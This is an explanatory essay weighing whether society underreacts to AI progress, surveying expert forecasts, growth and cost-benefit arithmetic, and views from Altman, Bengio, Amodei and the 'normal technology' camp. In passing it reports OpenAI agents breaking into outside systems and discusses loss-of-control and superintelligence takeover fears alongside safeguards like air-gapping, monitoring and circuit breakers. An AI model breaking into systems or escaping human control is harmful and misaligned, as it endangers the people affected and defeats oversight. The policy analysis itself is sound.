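# Whether society underreacts to progress in general-purpose AI, and why human-level machine intelligence could carry risks of its own

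## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Some researchers, company heads and politicians claim that society underreacts to progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They expect AI systems to match human thinking soon, and believe such machines would be dangerous in ways no earlier technology was. They also think the public, governments and companies are doing too little about the danger, or acting too late. Others reject the claim, some because they regard AI as an ordinary technology that will spread slowly, and some because they think present methods cannot reach human level.

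The forecast is nearly as old as the computer. Around 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He argued that once machines started to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May 1951, he defended the more modest view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1966, usually dated 1965), opens hopefully, with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

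*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013, still described the concern as present "in some quarters". Essays for general readers followed, including one by Sam Altman in 2015, the year he helped found the AI company OpenAI. Wide public debate began in 2023, after the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), another survey, mentions two widely signed open letters on AI safety from that year and regulatory efforts by governments across the world.

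### The machines

General-purpose AI is an AI system that can do many kinds of task without being built separately for each one, such as a chatbot that writes letters, translates and programs. Narrow AI does only one kind of task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Governments commissioned this review of the science after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

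Developers train such a system rather than writing out the rules by which it works. They pass very large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, and an algorithm adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model.

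FLOP per second measures speed. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a day (86,400 seconds) does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in total. People easily confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, and the mistake matters when they compare computers with brains, because estimates for the brain are usually speeds.

The capability trend is the change over time in what the best AI systems can do. It need not follow training compute, which measures an input to those systems. Bengio and colleagues describe how gains in 2025 came increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before answering. Capability is also uneven across tasks, so a trend on one kind of task is an unreliable guide to another. The best systems of that year answered expert-level science questions but still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.

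Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do roughly every cognitive task a person can, at least as well. Cognitive tasks include analysing data, writing and making decisions, but not physical work such as plumbing. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

Surveys often set the bar higher. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Some respondents were instead asked a similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations presumably consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend, and the researchers who ran the survey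 could not explain it. They repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The two dates had moved up to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

A looser definition produces very different answers. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said such a system already exists. The sample is small, but a date for "human-level AI" still means little unless we know which definition the forecaster used.

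Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of machines reaching the survey's threshold for human-level intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Growth by doubling

Much of the argument about trends concerns quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Such a quantity doubles in a fixed period, its doubling time, and obeys a simple formula:

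level = start × 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time, both in the same unit. If a quantity doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so after a year it is 2^3 = 8 times its original size. After three years it is 512 times its original size. With a doubling time of seven months, it is only about 35 times its original size after three years. A three-month difference in doubling time therefore leads to a more than tenfold difference in this example.

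The formula can be rearranged to give the doubling time from two measurements: d = t / log₂(level/start). According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems at the end of 2025 could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Task length therefore at least tripled in twelve months, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months or less.

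Whether d will stay constant is an empirical question that can't be answered from the formula. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop (for lack of data or energy, for instance), continue at its recent rate, or speed up sharply because AI systems begin to do AI research.

### Too little, compared with what?

Underreaction is a response that is smaller or later than the stakes and the evidence available at the time would justify. In *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014), the political scientist Moshe Maor defined policy underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response by policymakers to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all.

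Either wording needs a standard for what would have been an adequate response. Hindsight is a bad standard, because a government that ignores a known one-in-ten chance of disaster has underreacted even if the disaster never comes. Failing to prepare for a disaster that nobody could have foreseen is not underreaction. One common test in public policy research is proportion, meaning whether a measure's costs fit its benefits and its means fit its ends.

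Another test is whether industries that already manage dangerous machinery would tolerate similar risks. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe without further intervention. With cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said the nuclear power or aviation industry would treat risks at that level as intolerable, according to the GlobeNewswire press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

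The comparison gives "too small" a definite meaning, but it is a rough comparison. The study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also a $100 billion loss, which one severe hurricane can cause. Aviation regulators can draw on long accident records, whereas the AI figures are expert judgements about events that have mostly not happened.

A response can also be too large or too early. Policymakers who act before the evidence is firm may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Anyone who claims that society is underreacting implies that waiting is now the greater risk.

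It also matters whether concern, policy or private behaviour is supposed to be lagging. Concern is how worried people are. Policy is what governments require, forbid and pay for. Private behaviour is what individuals and companies do voluntarily, such as how a firm tests a model before selling it or whether a student picks a different career.

Public concern about AI, the laws that govern it, and its use can change separately. A September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Earlier that year, Bengio and colleagues found that most management of AI risk was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had written some of the practices into law. They also reported that at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week. Somebody can worry about AI, live under few laws that govern it, and use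 it daily. A lag in law is therefore weak evidence of a lag in concern, and vice versa.

### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the case for underreaction looks like this:

1. Machines can do what brains do.
2. The present trend leads there soon.
3. The arrival of such machines would carry new risks.
4. The response is too small for those risks.

The case needs all four premises, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each of the first three an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the three together 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 30% each, the result is under 3%. But the last premise is about whether the response matches the risk, and a risk does not have to be likely to deserve a response. People who think society underreacts can concede considerable doubt about timing and still hold that a one-in-ten chance of a permanent catastrophe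 calls for far more than governments have done. Their critics have to argue either that the chance is much smaller or that the proposed measures would not reduce it.

People who think the brain does something no computer could do reject the premise about brains. Few AI researchers seem to agree with them. Playtech reports that 3.9% of respondents in the Cybernews survey thought AGI was impossible.

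Many more people reject the premise about the trend. In the same survey, 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure that current methods suffice. Those who think that present AI will not reach human level do so on the grounds that a breakthrough is needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the contrary view and calls it "fairly likely" that AI will equal the best human researchers within the coming years. But people who think a breakthrough is needed don't necessarily expect a long wait. Two thirds of the Cybernews respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have believed both that it was that close and that it required a breakthrough.

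People who see AI as an ordinary technology mainly reject the premise about new risks. They can accept that the systems will keep improving, but they argue that a technology's effects arrive only as fast as firms, governments and households adopt it (a process called diffusion), which leaves time for familiar safeguards to work. On this view, the "soon" in the premise about the trend also matters much less, because a capable machine in a laboratory changes little by itself.

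Someone could accept every claim about AI's progress and risks and still deny that society underreacts. They might argue that governments are already doing about as much as the evidence supports, or that hasty rules would do more harm than good.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) provides some direct evidence on where people disagree about AI risk. The study used several language models to break down what guests said on the subject in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme that has featured many AI researchers. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, including unstated ones, and sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to look for the root disagreements, those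 that would remain if the others were settled.

The comparison covered 9,182 pairs on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For each kind of premise, the table shows its share in the arguments and its share of the root disagreements.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
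|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers spent much of their time on facts but disagreed mostly about causes and predictions. Koçak and colleagues give the example of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what today's systems can do. They disagree about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a serious failure could be corrected afterwards.

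The most common arguments fit the four premises fairly well. Ten optimistic speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which contradicts the premise about the trend. Six optimistic arguments were that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved, which goes against the premise about new risks. On the pessimistic side, twelve speakers feared a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people, and eleven arguments were that the technology would advance faster than human oversight.

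The guests all came from one podcast, whose host chose them, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they checked only the extraction of arguments, not the later comparison between speakers. Still, the result agrees with an earlier project of a quite different design, in which experts from opposing camps worked through their differences together for months. Those experts were also divided more by forecasts and causal models than by morals, and few had moved much closer by the end.

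## The view that society is underreacting

Sam Altman set out much of this view in two blog posts in early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. *Machine intelligence, part 1* opens with the claim that superhuman machine intelligence, his term for superintelligence, is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Machine intelligence, part 2* discusses what governments should do about it.

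Altman thought such a machine was "probably still decades away". He argued for acting early because people could infer little from the pace of progress so far. Programs and computers were both improving exponentially, he wrote, and software that improved itself would do the same. He wrote that progress might look slow for a long time "and then all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. A claim that allows for both outcomes is no use as a forecast, but it does give a reason not to infer from one slow decade that the next will be slow too.

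Altman also thought that people misjudge progress because they keep redefining intelligence. Once a program gets good at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or driving, they decide that the problem was never very hard, so the field never seems to advance. Redefining intelligence is sometimes reasonable, since a program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else is good evidence that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Altman partly conceded this, granting that narrow and general-purpose machines are very different and that forty years had brought little progress on learning or creativity. His complaint is stronger when a single system passes many unrelated tests.

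Altman gave several reasons why so few people were discussing remedies. Many were "almost proud" of believing that no computer would ever reproduce the algorithms in their neurons, so they saw no threat. Working out what to do was also very hard, and the world had more pressing problems. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that superintelligence would be dangerous but assume it was impossible or definitely far off.

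### What Altman proposed, and what he said later

Altman generally thought that governments over-regulated technology, but he made an exception for this one. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported the proposal in the first week of March. It had five parts:

1. Governments should watch progress. They should look for groups anywhere in the world that are training such a machine or getting help from one, and companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do. The companies could keep their methods secret.
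2. Developers should take precautions against accidents. Beyond a certain point they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
3. The first superintelligence should have built-in rules. It should do no harm to humanity, detect rival machines without acting against them, and otherwise leave the world alone.
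4. Groups that comply should receive plenty of research funding, especially for work on safety.
5. Regulation should provide a longer-term framework for living alongside such machines, perhaps by merging with them.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the built-in rules. He doubted that the precautions would stop anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. He thought American companies had too large a head start for a little regulation to let another country develop machine intelligence first.

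In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the US Senate an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke the licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023).

Two years later, Altman was much less keen on regulation. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records a Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz asked him about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous" and said he was nervous about standards being set too early. But he agreed with another senator that regulation should depend on the level of risk. Fortune (2025) reported that he faced little pushback for changing his position.

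OpenAI changed course again in September 2026, after some of its AI agents had broken into outside systems. It asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that the request included evaluation gates, which are tests before a model's release. Altman had called something similar disastrous sixteen months earlier, although a test need not involve a government licence.

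Parts of the 2015 list have reappeared in new forms. Altman once wanted human approval for each round of self-improvement, and OpenAI now holds that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. The company also writes a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before training runs it expects to make a model significantly more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*.

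Altman's view of foreign competition shifted over the same period. In 2015 he thought the American lead was too big for regulation to threaten. In 2025 he told the Senate that the lead was "not a huge amount of time", and that rules holding American companies back would send users to somebody else's product. In 2026 he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure could justify recklessness. Quotations from him for or against regulation should therefore include the year.

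### What others think is missing

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called society's response "incommensurate" with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress. They thought that AI might outperform people across many critical domains within the current decade or the next, and that society was already behind schedule. Climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, they wrote, and for AI "decades could be too long". The paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024, and its 25 authors include Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist known for his work on how people misjudge risk.

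They found both research and government inadequate. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and they wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Because the first figure is a share of papers and the second is a share of spending, comparing them gives only a rough idea of how large a change the group wanted.

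Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, and that relax if progress slows. Such rules would not commit anyone to a single forecast, but they do require somebody to measure capability. Their paper concedes that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot reliably rule them out, so a rule might not take effect when it should. Partly for this reason, they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, with safety cases like those in aviation. They also wanted governments to prepare now to license the most capable systems and, if necessary, to halt their development.

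Pete Buttigieg, a former US transportation secretary, is more concerned with daily life. His essay *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* mentions the physical dangers but focuses on work, wealth, citizenship and isolation. He expects changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in less time than an American student spends in high school. He thinks the response lacks the kind of "economic and political imagination" that the Great Depression and the Second World War called for. He criticises both the president and the opposition for not making their AI policies clear. His own essay is mainly a complaint that AI gets too little attention, and it proposes no specific measures.

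Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing tools, wrote for ordinary people. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compared February 2026 with February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He recalled that the whole world had changed within about three weeks. His main evidence came from his own job, where he would describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours, and come back to find it built and tested. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years.

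The comparison with Covid shows how small a fast-growing problem can look shortly before it becomes large. Some writers go further and argue that there will never be an unmistakable warning. Epidemiologists in February 2020, however, could count infections and watch the same disease spread in another country, while Shumer had one programmer's working week and the reports of people he knew. Programming may also be unusually easy to automate, because software can be tested as it is written. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accepted that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible.

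Shumer wants individuals to respond more, and advises them to pay for the best models, spend an hour a day experimenting with them, save money and avoid new debt. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, read Shumer's essay as a call to adopt AI with greater urgency. Much of Shumer's advice cannot help everyone at once because, as he says himself, the advantage of being early disappears when everybody catches on. It is advice on how to do well in an underreacting society, and it does little to make society react more. Saving money is an exception, since savings would still be useful if everyone had them.

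Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks legislation is lagging behind AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thought a competent security official might call that the most serious threat to national security in a century. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments had begun to act but were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He did not explain how he arrived at a year. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, rules that are a year behind fit systems that could complete tasks only an eighth as long as current systems can.

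Amodei wants aviation-style regulation for the most powerful models. An independent body would test each model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He also proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and possibly long-term income support if AI permanently reduces demand for labour. In medicine, however, he fears overreaction. He expects AI to produce better drugs, and more of them than regulators can handle, and wants faster approval.

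Until recently Amodei did not want binding rules for AI itself. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and he thought laws written then would probably miss the most important ones. Anthropic instead supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, turned out to be a serious cybersecurity risk. He and Bengio's group agree that governments are late in 2026, but they disagree about 2023, when Bengio's group already wanted mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences.

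Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, so they have an interest in people believing it is powerful. A United Nations scientific panel, which does not sell AI, reached a similar view in 2026. According to Business Standard, the panel found that AI is advancing faster than governments can measure or regulate it, and that AI companies themselves design most of the safety tests.

### The argument from unequal costs

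Most of these writers argue that failing to prepare for a disaster could be far worse than wasting some money and effort preparing for one that never comes. Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

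The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the chance of the disaster, r the share of that risk which a precaution removes, L the loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

or, rearranged, when p > C / (r × L). Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1,000 billion loss. Then C = 1, r = 0.1 and L = 1,000, and the threshold for p is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Someone who is 95% sure that no disaster is coming should still pay.

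The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. A precaution can also do harm. If it has a chance q of causing another disaster with a loss M, its expected harm is q × M, which adds to C. Where the table includes this added risk, q is 0.5% and M is 1,000, so the expected harm is 5.

| Case | C | r | L | Expected harm from the precaution | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
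| Precaution works less well | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Precaution hardly works | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Precaution adds a risk | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 6% |
| Precaution is expensive | 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Loss is far larger | 1 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.001% |

Nearly all of these inputs are guesses. The chance p comes from expert judgement because there is no record of such disasters to count. L depends on how people value lives, including those of future generations if humanity dies out. C is the easiest to estimate when the precaution is a test before release, because it is then mostly staff time and delay. For a long pause in AI development, C would include every medicine and invention the pause delays, and nobody knows what those are worth.

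The least certain input may be r, and if r is zero, no value of p or L can justify the cost. Some of the evidence that r could be small comes from people who want precautions. Altman doubted in 2015 that his own safeguards would prevent much. Amodei thinks that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort is likely to go to the ones that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He reports that Anthropic has repeatedly run into this problem with its voluntary safety rules.

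Very large values of L cause a different difficulty, because they push the threshold so low that the formula recommends almost any precaution against almost any imaginable catastrophe. But if the precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe of the same size, C hardly matters, and the question becomes whether p × r is larger than q. Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* reports that Altman named two ways AI could go badly: people might lose control of it, or one person, company or country might gain too much power through it. A precaution that puts AI in fewer hands could make the loss of control less likely and the concentration of power more likely.

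The argument is strongest for precautions that cost little unless the danger grows. Suppose a rule costs 1 but applies only if AI reaches some milestone, and the disaster cannot happen before then. If the chance of reaching the milestone is one in five, the rule's expected cost falls to 0.2, and the threshold in the starting example falls from 1% to 0.2%. Disclosure laws and government expertise can also be worthwhile even if they remove little risk by themselves, because they may raise r for later government measures.

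### Prepare, slow down or stop

People who agree that society underreacts want it to respond in quite different ways. Buttigieg and Shumer want society to prepare. Buttigieg assumes AI will develop swiftly "no matter what", and Shumer wants people to use it more. In his June essay, Amodei proposed letting governments block a dangerous model, but he proposed no general limit on the pace of development. He thought more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and warned against getting ahead of the evidence.

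By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace, and Altman agreed, though NDTV Profit quotes him as saying, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". Development would slow when safety measures needed time to catch up. Slowing down makes sense if it raises r by giving researchers time to find safeguards that work, but it makes less sense if they must build a system before they can study its dangers, or if rivals who do not slow down overtake those who do.

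*Taking control* (2023) comes closer to demanding a stop. It proposes confining work on the most advanced AI to a secure international facility that keeps the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. Private companies would have to give up such work. The proposal depends on the conditions of the time, when AI was already powerful enough to alarm governments but not yet powerful enough to wipe people out, and only a few companies could build it.

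Bengio and colleagues fall between these positions. They want governments to be able to halt development but do not ask for a halt now, and they say that "extreme governance measures" would be needed if ensuring safety remains too difficult. How far someone moves from favouring preparation towards favouring a halt therefore depends largely on how hard they think the technical problem is. Someone who expects safety research to succeed with a modest delay has little reason to support a halt, while someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence will see tests and audits as precautions with an r close to zero.

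## The view that AI is an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from how people use it, so they pay more attention to its spread than to progress in the laboratory. Proposals to slow or halt AI development usually assume instead that the danger grows with the systems' abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. According to Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, they meant it as a follow-up to their bestseller *AI Snake Oil*.

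Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal." Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal, and Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. He and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, and think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They call this the median outcome and do not give it a probability.

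### Why they expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion brings the products into wide use. Most of the economic effect comes with diffusion, so rapid progress in methods may change little for years.

Their main example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to it gained little at first. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers, which took a lot of experimenting.

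AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, for example who is likely to commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

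Learning is also slower when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, and its lost games harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar process of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road.

The evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is more ambiguous for everyday uses, because many people have tried generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) but spend little of their working time on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Generative AI reached that 40% in two years, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a chatbot costs almost nothing to try, while a computer was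 expensive.

They also doubt that test scores show how useful an AI is. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembered knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work has no single right answer. In May 2026 Google claimed that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues replied in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long. They also wrote that Google had not released the code or logs, and had not reported checking whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

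Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis concerns what happens after a model exists, so the best test of it is adoption. A disappointing model doesn't prove them right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people thought it a letdown. They also admit that the thesis seems almost tautological to those who hold it.

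The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts much faster change, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. Electricity is a weaker precedent if AI becomes good at management and engineering, because a capable enough AI system might suggest a better factory layout and do much of the reorganising itself, which an electric motor could not.

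### The slowest part of the job

Some economists reach a similar conclusion from the history of growth. In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, Amar Bhidé compares AI to telephones and vaccines rather than nuclear weapons. He argues that steam engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines all evolved gradually, through the efforts of many people without central direction. The mRNA vaccines are an awkward example because, although they followed decades of research, they reached hundreds of millions of people within about a year once they worked.

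The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) explains how a bottleneck can hold back a whole economy. The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who noted in the 1960s that the least productive sector can limit growth when the others advance quickly.

Suppose that AI makes 80% of a job instant and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Someone who used to spend ten hours on a report now spends two, so output rises fivefold. Further improvements to the 80% achieve nothing, because it already takes no time. More generally, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, output is multiplied by

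gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The Gradient gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster, the economy may only double in size because people still want buildings. The formula gives that result if writing is initially half of the work.

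The same table shows why bottlenecks are little comfort to someone who expects AI to do nearly everything. Automating 95% of the work instead of 80% quadruples the maximum gain, and automating the last 5% removes the limit. The argument therefore implies modest gains for as long as some essential task can't be automated, and possibly enormous gains afterwards, but it can't be used to estimate how long that will take.

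The Gradient expects AI to take a long time to transform the economy. Laboratory work requires physical work as well as ideas, and much expert knowledge has never been written down. Institutions can also refuse to automate. Drivers on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but job postings for radiologists later reached a record high in 2021. Some of The Gradient's technical evidence is now out of date, however. It treated OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a hint that increasing scale was no longer worthwhile, but GPT-5 came out two years later.

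### Adoption in 2026

Firms have taken up AI steadily since then. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) discuss the survey. At that growth rate, adoption would double in about 28 months, several times longer than the recent doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The comparison is rough because adoption cannot pass 100%, while task length has no such limit.

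Large companies have adopted AI faster, but with little additional benefit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Programming is the most interesting case because AI is unusually good at it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase. A bottleneck in the other work needed for a release could produce this pattern. For example, if writing code were about 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30%. The 36% is an illustration,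 not a measurement, and the 180% is the top of the researchers' range.

The three sets of figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than they fit any forecast of sudden upheaval. But they would look much the same in the early years of a fast transition, when firms have bought the tools but not yet reorganised around them.

AI companies are also an exception to slow diffusion, since they can use their own systems without waiting for anybody else. Narayanan told the machine-learning researchers that the need to adapt had reached their own field first. He thinks his framework holds unless a discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. One example would be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems faster. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

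### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They reject the scale of intelligence that people who worry about superintelligence often picture, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and future machines far above. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more such tool. *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a podcast interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, takes its title from this distinction.

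The distinction changes where Narayanan and Kapoor would put safeguards. In the usual story, AI becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and people lose control. Many safety researchers expect powerful systems to appear, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from acquiring power. They want companies to audit and monitor AI, give each program access only to what it needs, and build in circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI, and think the market will encourage this because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable.

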